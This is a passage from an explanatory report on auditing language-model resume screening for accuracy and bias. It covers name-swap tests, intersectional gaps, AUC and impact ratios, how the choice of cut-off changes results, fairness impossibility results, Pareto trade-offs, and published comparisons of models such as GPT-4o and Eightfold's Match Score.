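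Testing gender and race separately can miss a disadvantage that affects only one combination of the two. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious resumes, in which researchers randomly varied names, experience, education and skills. Leading models favored women but put Black men at a disadvantage. Comparing all women with all men, or all Black with all White candidates, would not have shown that the disadvantaged group was Black men.

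A name-swap test also can't detect bias that comes from the rest of the resume. A tool that deletes names before scoring would pass automatically. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the Texas applications, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple statistical model could still predict both traits quite accurately from the remaining text.

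### Comparing a name effect with the effect of a qualification

How much a 1-point gap between names matters on a 100-point scale depends on how strongly the model's scores respond to qualifications. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell by 12.5 points when the resume lost three required qualifications, or about 4 points each. A 1-point gap would therefore equal about a quarter of a qualification for that model. If another model took off only 1.5 points for the same three qualifications, the same gap would equal two of them.

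The tester can calculate this directly:

relative name effect = average score gap between names / average score drop when a required qualification is missing

Gaebler and colleagues instead divided their gaps by the standard deviation of the scores. That makes models with different scales comparable, but even random scores have a standard deviation, so the result doesn't show how much a name affects the score compared with anything relevant to the job.

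The opening example shows that the same bias matters more when the AUC is low. With an AUC of 0.76, suitable candidates score 1 standard deviation higher on average, so a penalty of 0.3 standard deviations against group B cancels 30% of that advantage. With an AUC of 0.56, suitable candidates score only 0.2 standard deviations higher. The same penalty is then larger than the advantage, so a random suitable candidate from group B would lose to a random unsuitable one from group A 53% of the time. The overall AUC would be 0.56 with or without the penalty.

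If a missing qualification hardly changes a model's scores, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio becomes unstable. The tester should then report both effects separately, each with its interval.

### Averages that hide opposite gaps

An average name effect of zero can result from two real effects that cancel out. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) found this pattern for gender. The study had six language models generate 35,280 resumes for 98 occupations, or 60 per model and occupation, with randomly assigned genders. Elass (2024) had registered the plan in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The models would be told that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender.

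According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor at Toulouse Business School, commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He put the gap at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where women held fewer than 10% of jobs, female candidates were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

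Carrasco Farré considers the differences small but points out that they can decide who passes a cut-off. A gap of 4.8 points matters more when fewer people pass. Women's impact ratio is 0.90 if 50% of men pass, but 0.76 if only 20% do.

Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern in more than 14,000 synthetic resumes for six types of job in Mexico. When they changed only the name and stated gender, women's resumes for truck driving jobs scored higher as men's, and men's resumes for nursing or primary school teaching jobs scored higher as women's. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to the US labor market or to one way of generating resumes.

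These findings may explain part of the disagreement between older studies. The Texas applications were all for teaching, an occupation with many women, so the higher ratings for women there fit the pattern. But occupation can't be the only explanation, because the PNAS results also varied by model and by whether a name or an explicit statement signaled gender.

Testing each occupation separately brings back the problem of small samples. With 98 occupations, a test at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if no model had any bias. Averaging the absolute sizes of the gaps doesn't help either, because random gaps would no longer cancel out. It is better to test whether the gap changes with the share of women in the occupation. This test uses all the data at once and can detect a pattern that an overall average would hide.

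In the PNAS study, telling the model to be neutral left much of the bias in place, so employers can't rely on that instruction alone. According to SMC España, telling the model to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, many times the original gap.

### Separating qualifications from names and addresses

Real applicants from different groups can differ in qualifications, names and addresses at once. An impact ratio combines the effects of all these differences, while a name-swap test isolates only the effect of the name. Yu, Park and Moon (2026) tried to separate the effects in *PopResume*. They created 60,884 resumes for five occupations using US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with gender, race and age roughly as they do among US workers. Four text models and four models that read images then scored the resumes from 0 to 100.

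The method splits the difference in average scores between two groups into parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses

Suppose men average 70 points and women 66. The researchers estimate what men would score if their education, experience, names and addresses were distributed like women's. If that estimate is 67, 3 of the 4 points come through these details and 1 point is a direct effect of gender. If changing only education and experience would lower men's average to 68, qualifications account for 2 of the 3 points, and names and addresses account for the other. This split can depend on which set of details changes first, so they average over both orders.

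Yu, Park and Moon regard the effect through qualifications as potentially legitimate and the one through names and addresses as discriminatory. They looked for five patterns in 120 tests of gender and race, some of which fit more than one pattern:

| Pattern | Tests |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the resume doesn't state gender or race | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with no clear total | 6 of 120 |
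| An effect only through qualifications | 6 of 120 |
| An effect only through names and addresses | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both | 53 of 120 |

In the second row, too, comparing group averages would show nothing wrong. The case in the last row is more common and harder to judge from an impact ratio, because legitimate and discriminatory effects contribute to the same gap or partly hide each other. The third and fourth rows are weaker evidence, because with 95% intervals about six of 120 tests would show a given effect by chance alone.

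A model that sees only text can learn about gender only from that text, so strictly there should be no direct effect. Yu, Park and Moon conclude that the models inferred gender or race from details such as names. Their analysis sorted details with many possible values into broad categories, so some of the effect they call direct may come from particular names. That effect would be discriminatory either way, but reclassifying it would change the split between the first and fourth rows.

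They acknowledge that their sorting is also partly a moral and legal choice. If women have fewer years of experience because they took time off to raise children, a model that gives a higher score for each extra year produces a gap between men's and women's scores through qualifications. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the extra years make people better at the job. The synthetic resumes have no labels for suitability, so they provide no way to check this.

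### Within-group and cross-group AUCs

If the tester has labels, the candidates in an ordinary accuracy test can also provide AUCs within and across groups. The overall AUC is their weighted average:

overall AUC = Σ (share of suitable candidates from group *a*) × (share of unsuitable candidates from group *b*) × AUC(*a*, *b*)

The sum covers every combination of groups, including each group with itself. In the opening example, all four weights are one quarter, so the sum is the average of 0.760, 0.760, 0.821 and 0.690, which is 0.758.

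Comparing within-group AUCs shows whether the model ranks one group's candidates less accurately than another's. A model can do this without penalizing the group, for example if it doesn't understand foreign degrees and scores the people who hold them almost at random. The comparison would also reveal that an employer picks the best-qualified men and a random selection of women, even if the impact ratio is 1. But it can't detect a penalty that lowers all of a group's scores equally.

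Cross-group AUCs detect such penalties, but they don't prove that the model caused the gap. Candidates are labeled only as suitable or unsuitable, so those with the same label can still differ. If the suitable candidates in group A have more experience than those in group B, a model that rewards experience will score group A's further above the unsuitable candidates of either group, even if it would give identical resumes from the two groups the same score.

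A name-swap test on labeled resumes solves this problem. Every resume appears under names from both groups, so qualifications are identical across the groups for both suitable and unsuitable candidates. Apart from chance, a gap between the two cross-group AUCs can then come only from the names. The gap also shows how often the name effect would rank an unsuitable candidate above a suitable one, which an average score difference does not show.

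With ordinary applicants, these measures need large samples because they divide the candidates into smaller sets. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the cross-group gap of 0.13 in the opening example a margin of error of ±0.17 with 100 candidates per group, 25 of them suitable, and ±0.08 with 400 per group. A test could therefore be large enough to measure the overall AUC well but too small to detect this penalty.

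### Equal error rates at the cut-off

Cross-group AUCs cover every possible cut-off, but only the one the employer uses affects applicants. At that cut-off, the tester can compare the groups' error rates. Equal opportunity means the model selects the same share of suitable candidates from each group. Equalized odds also requires it to select the same share of unsuitable candidates from each group.

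The 0.3-point penalty violates both. The model selects 57% of suitable candidates from group A and 45% from group B, and it selects 20% of unsuitable candidates from group A and 13% from group B. Unlike the impact ratio, these rates show directly that suitable people in group B are less likely to be selected, and differences in base rates can't produce the gap on their own. As with cross-group AUCs, the gap can still come from differences in how strong each group's suitable candidates are.

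A model with equal error rates for men and women at one cut-off may have unequal rates at another. The model in the first section that subtracted two points from every woman's score had equal error rates at a cut-off of 7 but not at 8.

Biased labels can also make unequal treatment look equal. Model B in the earlier example copied a company's bias against women with career breaks, so the company's records showed no errors in either group. A name-swap test wouldn't reveal this bias either, because the model responds to the career break, not the name. The tester would have to add a career break to otherwise identical resumes and see whether the score falls.

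Each measure can miss some kinds of bias, so testers often compute several. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, applied nine measures to ten versions of a set of 100 synthetic candidates. The set included candidates who didn't fit the jobs, so the test could also show whether a signal of group membership wrongly promoted someone. Score changes, shortlist places and error rates all stayed within their limits, but two ranking measures gave borderline warnings.

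One of those warnings concerned the neutral version, which had no group signal. If a measure flags a neutral resume, it is probably picking up noise or its limit is too strict. With 90 checks at a 5% significance level, four or five false alarms would be expected even without any bias. Yashwant and colleagues corrected their significance tests for this. A tester should also choose the main measure and the smallest gap that matters before seeing any scores, because with enough measures it is easy to find one that passes.

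## Setting the cut-off: when accuracy and fairness pull apart

An AUC covers every cut-off, but *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that researchers have mostly judged the fairness of risk scores at a fixed cut-off. An impact ratio depends on the cut-off, so a tester has to know roughly what share of applicants the employer will select before calculating it.

### Stricter cut-offs widen the gap

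Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. That is a small gap, since a random member of the lower-scoring group still outscores a random member of the other group 44% of the time. But, like the 0.3-point penalty in the previous section, it matters more at stricter cut-offs:

| Selected from the higher-scoring group | Selected from the lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
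|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52.1% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.61 |

A tool can pass the four-fifths rule when the cut-off is the median score but fail it when an employer selects a smaller share of applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues used the median, which selects about half of applicants. An employer with 300 applicants and ten interview slots selects only about 3%, and at that rate the same score differences could produce much lower ratios between groups' selection rates.

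Groups with the same average score can still have very different selection rates at a strict cut-off. If one group's scores are 10% less spread out, a cut-off that selects 60% of the more varied group selects 61% of the other. A cut-off that selects 2% of the more varied group selects only 1.1% of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.56. *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (2022) similarly argues that when a job has a single opening, simply hiring the top scorer is unfair, even if the scores ignore group membership, because as the number of applicants grows, the competition is increasingly between extreme scores rather than between typical members of each group.

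Strict cut-offs also select few people. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the last row of the table would represent 20 people selected from one group and 12 from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. The tester should report the impact ratio at the employer's planned selection rate and at a few higher ones. A ratio that falls steadily as the cut-off rises is better evidence of a real gap than a single low ratio.

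### A more accurate model can have a lower impact ratio

Take two groups of equal size, with base rates of 30% in group A and 20% in group B. The model has no group penalty. Unsuitable candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and suitable candidates' scores one with an average of *d*, whichever group they belong to. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so the difference between two random scores has a standard deviation of √2, and

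AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For any cut-off *c*, a group with base rate *b* has the selection rate

*b* × [1 − Φ(*c* − *d*)] + (1 − *b*) × [1 − Φ(*c*)]

The employer sets *c* so that the average of the two groups' selection rates is 25%:

| AUC | *d* | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's impact ratio | Suitable among those selected |
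|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 1.00 | 25% |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 0.87 | 51% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 28.0% | 22.0% | 0.79 | 70% |
| 1.00 | – | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.67 | 100% |

As the model gets better at finding suitable people, each group's selection rate gets closer to its base rate. In this example, the impact ratio drops below four-fifths once the AUC passes about 0.88.

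The less accurate model can still be worse for group B. If each group has 500 applicants, an employer using the model with an AUC of 0.90 selects 110 people from group B, 70 of them suitable. With the 0.76 model, the employer selects 116, but only 51 of them are suitable. An employer who chose the weaker model for its higher impact ratio would select six more people from group B but turn away 19 more of the group's suitable candidates.

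### When accuracy and fairness improve together

Accuracy and fairness don't conflict in this way if the base rates are equal and the gap in selection rates comes from the model's errors. Suppose 25% of both groups are suitable. The model has an AUC of 0.90 within group A, but it doesn't recognize the foreign degrees that many people in group B hold. Suitable candidates in group B therefore score only slightly above unsuitable ones, and the AUC within that group is 0.60. If the employer again selects 25% overall, group B's impact ratio is 0.58, and 53% of those selected are suitable. If the developer fixes the problem and raises the AUC within group B to 0.90, the impact ratio rises to 1.00, the share of selected candidates who are suitable rises to 70%, and the overall AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.90.

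Biased labels can make a trade-off appear where none exists. In the earlier example of women with career breaks, the fair model had a lower AUC than the biased one only because the company's records contained the same bias.

A tester who finds a low impact ratio should therefore look for errors before accepting that the employer must choose between accuracy and fairness. Unequal within-group AUCs, name effects and doubtful labels all suggest that the employer could improve both.

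### Fairness criteria that can't all hold at once

When base rates differ, some measures of fairness will conflict with each other unless the model is perfect. In the example with an AUC of 0.76, the employer selects 51% of suitable and 16% of unsuitable candidates from each group, so the error rates are equal. But a recruiter would find that 57% of the people selected from group A were suitable, compared with only 44% from group B.

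Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this conflict follows from a simple equation. In the terms of resume screening, with *b* for a group's base rate:

share of unsuitable selected = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − precision) / precision × share of suitable selected

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, the share of suitable candidates selected and the share of unsuitable candidates selected can't both be the same across the groups.

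Chouldechova tried to settle a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova reanalyzed data on 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants had reoffended, and found that both claims held. Because the groups reoffended at such different rates, equal precision made unequal error rates unavoidable.

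Requiring equal precision in hiring could seriously disadvantage the group with the lower base rate. In the example, the employer would have to raise group B's cut-off until 57% of the people selected from that group were suitable. The employer would then select only 25% of group B's suitable candidates instead of 51%, and group B's impact ratio would fall from 0.87 to 0.33.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that doesn't depend on a cut-off. It concerns scores that are probabilities, and three conditions:

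- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that among people with a score of 0.7, 70% are suitable in either group.
- Suitable people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unsuitable people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. The example's base rates show why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Call the average score of suitable people *P* and that of unsuitable people *N*. If both are the same in the two groups, then

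0.3*P* + 0.7*N* = 0.3

0.2*P* + 0.8*N* = 0.2

Subtracting one equation from the other gives *P* − *N* = 1, which is possible only if every suitable person scores 1 and every unsuitable person scores 0.

A tester can convert a language model's rating from 1 to 10 into a probability by replacing it with the share of candidates with that rating who are suitable. The theorem then applies if each rating corresponds to the same share in both groups. It also applies to human recruiters, because it makes no assumption about where the scores come from. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that all three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

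These results don't determine which criterion an employer should give up. Chouldechova finds equal selection rates hard to justify when predicting crime, but considers them well suited to employment, where the law may require them. Both proofs also use the labels as given. If group B's base rate is lower only because past managers underrated its members, correcting the labels would remove the conflict.

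### Equal error rates and the less accurate group

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* how to equalize an existing model's error rates across groups without retraining it. They drew a separate ROC curve for each group. Equal error rates, which they called equalized odds, require both groups to be at the same point on the graph.

If one group's ROC curve lies below the other's, an employer who wants equalized odds can use only points on or below the lower curve. Suppose the AUC is 0.90 within group A and 0.76 within group B, with bell curves as before. A cut-off that selects 10% of unsuitable candidates in each group selects 70% of the suitable ones in group A but only 39% in group B. To equalize the odds while still selecting 10% of unsuitable candidates, the employer has to reduce group A's 70% to 39%. One way is to lower group A's cut-off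 until 85% of suitable and 22% of unsuitable candidates pass, then use a lottery to select 46% of those who pass. The employer gains nothing from this, and nobody in group B is better off. Hardt and colleagues see the requirement as an incentive, because the employer can improve the results only by getting better at judging the group it judges worst.

The employer can achieve equal opportunity without a lottery, because this standard concerns only the suitable candidates. By using a lower cut-off for group B, the employer can select 60% of the suitable candidates in each group. It will then also select 23% of group B's unsuitable candidates, compared with 6% of group A's. The employer interviews more unsuitable people because of the model's inaccuracy, but suitable people in group B no longer miss out because of it.

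Hardt and colleagues estimated what these rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. They assumed that a loan pays off if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The highest profit came from a separate cut-off for each racial group, set where 82% of people with that score don't default. The other rules kept these shares of that profit:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
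|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Equal selection rates | 69.8% |

Under the single cut-off, Black people who would have repaid a loan had a much harder time getting one than others who would have repaid. Requiring equal selection rates reversed that disadvantage.

The method requires reliable labels and knowledge of each applicant's group at the time of the decision. Even then, equal error rates don't prove that a model is fair. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics. In one, the score uses a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it uses something that directly affects the outcome and differs between groups, such as income in a loan decision. No test based only on scores, groups and labels can distinguish these cases, so the tester has to examine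 which inputs affect the model's scores.

### Pareto curves in personnel selection

Industrial psychologists faced this problem long before language models, because cognitive ability tests predict job performance but also show large score gaps between racial groups. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, calculated how much an employer could gain by weighting several tests differently.

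They used a Pareto curve, which shows the best quality an employer can get at each impact ratio. A point is on the curve if no other set of weights would improve one of the two without worsening the other. In their example, an employer hires 15% of applicants, of whom three-quarters are White and one-quarter Black, using a cognitive ability test, a structured interview, a conscientiousness test and biographical data. Quality is the expected job performance of those hired, in standard deviations:

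| Impact ratio | Quality | Weight of the cognitive ability test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.78 | 28% |
| 0.48 | 0.74 | 9% |
| 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.47 | 0% |

Giving up only 5% of the quality raises the share of Black applicants hired from about 5.5% to 8.3%. Reaching an impact ratio of four-fifths means giving up 40%, because nearly 80% of the weight then goes to the conscientiousness test, which predicts performance less well than the others. Poor weights can also reduce both quality and fairness. At an impact ratio of 0.48, the worst combination has a quality of only 0.52.

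Much of the gap in the first row comes from the tests rather than from differences in job performance. In the data that De Corte and colleagues used, the groups differed by 1.00 standard deviations in cognitive test scores but by only about 0.23 in job performance. An employer who could predict performance perfectly and hired the best 15% would have an impact ratio of about 0.69, which is far above 0.30 but still fails the four-fifths rule.

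The curve assumes that test scores and performance follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups. Its inputs come from summaries of many earlier studies, so a particular employer's curve may look different. *Designing Pareto-Optimal Selection Systems for Multiple Minority Subgroups and Multiple Criteria* (De Corte, Sackett and Lievens, 2024) points out that the usual methods can handle only one minority group and one measure of performance. *Pareto-optimal predictor composite formation* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2008) stresses that the trade-off arises because validity and equal selection are different, though not opposite, goals.

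An employer could draw such a curve for a language model that rates several things separately. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, had their models rate experience, professionalism and fit, and give an overall recommendation. The employer would have to check the chosen weights on new candidates, since weights that look best in one sample usually do worse in the next.

### Ways of choosing whom to select

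The example with base rates of 30% and 20% can also be used to compare ways of selecting 250 people from 1,000 applicants, using the same model with an AUC of 0.90:

| Method | B's impact ratio | Suitable people among the 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs that find the most suitable people | 0.60 | 176 |
| One cut-off for everyone | 0.79 | 175 |
| Score band with a lottery | 0.79 | 171 |
| Separate cut-offs that give equal selection rates | 1.00 | 173 |

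**One cut-off for everyone** is the simplest method and the easiest to explain to applicants. The employer can set it by the number of interview slots or by the value of an interview. If an interview costs $200 and finding a suitable person is worth $1,000, it makes financial sense to interview anyone with at least a 20% chance of being suitable. The tester must first convert the scores into probabilities. The first row of the table shows that a single cut-off gives up a little accuracy for fairness, because group B has a lower base rate and an employer interested only in finding suitable people would set a higher cut-off for that group.

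Separate cut-offs can achieve equal selection rates here with only two or three fewer suitable people selected. They also change which suitable people the employer selects, now 75% of those in group B and 65% of those in group A.

The main obstacle in the United States is the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which bars employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This also rules out within-group norming, which ranks applicants only against others in the same group. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) explains that many companies apply diversity rules to the shortlist because US law prohibits quotas in the final hiring decision. But the 1991 ban isn't limited to final decisions, so separate cut-offs for a shortlist are also risky.

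Shortlists with equal numbers of women and men may also achieve less than they seem to. Parasurama and Ipeirotis simulated such shortlists using data on nearly 800,000 applicants to eight US technology companies. In jobs where women were the minority, they made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, they made up only 36% of the finalists. Because the cut-off for women was lower, the shortlisted women had lower scores on average, and hiring managers who valued the same things as the algorithm rejected more of them. An algorithm that looked for good candidates whom managers tend to overlook produced better results, with little loss in quality. The simulations assume that the managers are unbiased.

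With **score bands**, an employer treats everyone within a range of scores as equal, on the grounds that small differences are mostly noise. A language model that scores in whole numbers creates bands automatically. In the Texas school district data, GPT-3.5 gave 23% of applicants the top rating, so an employer who wanted only the best 10% would have needed another way to choose among them. In the table, the band is 0.6 standard deviations wide. The employer accepts everyone above it and fills the remaining places by lottery from those within it. This hardly changes the impact ratio, because the band contains nearly the same mix of groups as the applicants who would otherwise have filled those places. Favoring group B within the band would raise the ratio but bring back the legal risk of treating groups differently.

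**Changing the predictors** means changing what the score rewards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, list how well common hiring methods predict job performance and how far Black and White candidates' average scores differ:

| Predictor | Correlation with job performance | Black–White gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
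| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| General mental ability test | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The last row is the most relevant to resumes. A model that gives higher scores for every extra year of experience may widen the gap between groups while barely improving its predictions of who will do the job well. An employer could tell the model to check for the required experience and ignore anything beyond it, then repeat the accuracy and bias tests.

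Psychologists disagree about some of these figures. Earlier research put the correlation for mental ability tests at 0.51, and Cucina and Hayes (2023) dispute the newer, lower estimate. In *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, Berry, Lievens and colleagues used the newer figures and found that dropping mental ability tests generally reduces accuracy little or not at all and makes selection considerably more equal. Reaching an impact ratio of 0.80 still required some loss of accuracy, though less than researchers had thought.

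Employers who train their own models can also change the training data. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) found that oversampling made the model less accurate, too.

An employer should choose its method before scoring real applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates would have been promoted. *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off* (Rupp, Song and Strah, 2020) discusses how opponents might challenge Pareto weighting in court and how an employer could defend it.

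### Whether to give up accuracy for more equal selection

One argument for accepting a lower AUC is that the AUC measures agreement with imperfect labels. A drop from 0.76 to 0.75 may be smaller than the test's margin of error, while the gap in selection rates directly affects applicants. Under US law, employers are also expected to look for alternatives that are about as valid and have less adverse impact. De Corte and colleagues note that what counts as "substantially equal" validity is a value judgment, and that some people would allow a loss of 1% and others 10%. Olenick and Somaraju (2023) argue that the debate should also consider the benefits of diversity. If a more varied workforce helps a company, a measure of accuracy based on each candidate separately will miss that benefit.

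The main argument against taking group identity into account is that some suitable applicants lose their places to less suitable ones because of their group, even though they may have had no advantage over the people who replace them. The employer can also end up with far fewer suitable hires if the groups' base rates differ widely or suitable people are rare. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* concludes that taking identity into account may be costly where managers have little bias and disadvantaged communities have had much less access to education and training. It recommends judging applicants without regard to identity while trying to attract more well-qualified women and minorities. This increases the number of suitable applicants from those groups without changing anyone's score, but it takes time and doesn't help people who have already applied.

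The strength of both arguments depends on the size of the loss, which varies greatly between the examples. With equal selection rates, the employer with 250 places loses less than 2% of the suitable people it would otherwise have found, but the lender loses 30% of its profit. An employer should therefore estimate the loss on its own candidates. If the loss is small, the case for more equal selection is strong, provided the method is legal. A fixed target of 0.80 is harder to defend, because even a perfect model can fail to meet it.

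## What studies that measured both accuracy and fairness found

Castleman and colleagues point out that most research on bias in AI hiring tools doesn't check whether the tools can recognize the better candidate. The few studies that report both accuracy and fairness show how well the patterns described above hold for real models.

### Nine language models and one commercial product

Anzenberg and colleagues compared nine general-purpose language models with Match Score, a model that their employer, Eightfold, had trained on past hiring outcomes. All ten scored the same 10,000 or so pairs without personal details, with employers' decisions as labels and each model's median score as its cut-off. The last three columns give the lowest impact ratio for either gender, any racial group and any combination of the two:

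| Model | AUC | Gender | Race | Race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
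| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

Five of the language models had an AUC of 0.76, but their lowest racial impact ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.786. Across all nine models, the correlation between AUC and this ratio was almost zero. The AUCs were so close together that they show little about how fair a much more accurate model would be. Still, an employer choosing among these nine couldn't have used AUC to find the fairest. One fairness figure didn't predict the others either. For example, DeepSeek R1 had the best racial ratio of the nine but one of the worst ratios for race and gender combined.

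Some of the spread comes from the cut-off. Many candidates tied at the median, so the models selected different shares of the pool: GPT-4o took about 68% and Llama 4 Maverick about 54%. GPT-4o selected 76.6% of Asian and 59.3% of Native American candidates, and Llama 4 Maverick selected 66.2% and 46.2%. If the scores follow bell curves, the gap between these two groups was 0.49 standard deviations for GPT-4o and 0.51 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama's impact ratio is lower mainly because it selected fewer people. (Its selection rates give a ratio of 0.698, so the 0.689 in the table is probably a slip in the paper.)

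The lowest ratio also tends to come from the smallest and noisiest group. Without Native American candidates, GPT-4o's lowest racial ratio would be 0.841, which passes the four-fifths rule. The reported margin of ±0.071 implies that there were roughly 300 to 400 Native American candidates. Llama 4 Maverick's low ratio is more reliable, because Hispanic candidates, presumably a much larger group, had a ratio of 0.705.

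### Eightfold's claim that there is no trade-off

Match Score had the highest AUC and the highest racial impact ratio. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

Its AUC lead of 0.08 over the best language models is too large to be chance. The reported 95% interval is 0.85 ± 0.004, but with 5,000 pairs of each label, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.004 and a 95% interval of ±0.008. The reported margin therefore looks like one standard error. The lead is still about ten times the wider margin.

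Match Score's higher AUC may not mean that it assesses candidates better. Eightfold, which sells Match Score, took the pairs from its own audit data. Recruiters may have seen the Match Score before they decided whom to interview, which could have biased the labels in its favor. For example, if its true AUC were 0.77 but recruiters had decided a third of the cases purely by whether the score was above the median, its measured AUC would be 0.85, assuming bell-curve score distributions and equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful candidates. Match Score could also have learned from past outcomes which kinds of job accept more applicants, which would raise an AUC pooled across jobs but not the AUC within a job.

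The fairness result is harder to interpret because Anzenberg and colleagues don't report the groups' base rates. Match Score selected between 64.3% and 67.2% of each racial group. If half of all candidates are suitable and the model has no group penalty, an AUC of 0.85 would produce rates this close only if the base rates were within about six percentage points of each other. In that case, there would have been little conflict between accuracy and equal selection. But this would count against the language models, because GPT-4o's selection rates should then have differed by about two points, and they differed by 17. If the base rates were further apart, Match Score must have been scoring some groups higher than their labels justify, and some of GPT-4o's gap may have reflected the labels.

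Neither Match Score nor the language models were given candidates' race or sex, so leaving this information out can't explain why Match Score did better, although Anzenberg and colleagues suggest that outcomes are fairest when a model never uses it. More likely reasons are Match Score's training on hiring data or the safeguards that Eightfold says it built in.

Match Score beat nine other models on both AUC and impact ratio, which shows that the nine were below the Pareto curve and that an employer could improve on them in both respects. Match Score itself could still face a trade-off. To find out, Eightfold would have to vary the model's weights and see whether the impact ratio could rise further without lowering the AUC.

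Match Score's gaps between racial groups should stay small under a stricter cut-off. If each group's scores followed a bell curve and an employer set the cut-off to select the top 10% of the highest-scoring group, the lowest ratio of selection rates would be about 0.87 for Match Score and about 0.38 for GPT-4o. Anzenberg and colleagues could have checked this with the scores they already had.

### Choosing the better of two resumes

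Castleman and colleagues used known-superiority pairs, in which one resume is known to be better, so they did not rely on employers' decisions. They took 186 job descriptions in 25 categories from the hiring platform Greenhouse and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write resumes that differed by one, two or three qualifications. Nine models compared the resumes in pairs and chose the better one or neither.

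The table shows six of the nine. In each range, the lower figure is for resumes Claude wrote and the higher is for resumes Gemini wrote.

| Model | Better one chosen, one qualification apart | Better one chosen, three apart | Errors in which the model chose neither | One apart, with half points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 93% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 90% | 0.93 |
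| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 94% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 93% | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 35% | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 94% | 0.72 |

In the last column, a model gets half a point whenever it chose neither candidate. The calculation assumes that the mix of errors was the same at every distance. The two Llama models score the same on this measure. The smaller one named the better candidate far more often, but it also often chose the weaker one, while the larger model mostly chose neither. For high-stakes decisions, Castleman and colleagues prefer the error of choosing neither, because a person can review the undecided cases and the better candidate isn't rejected outright.

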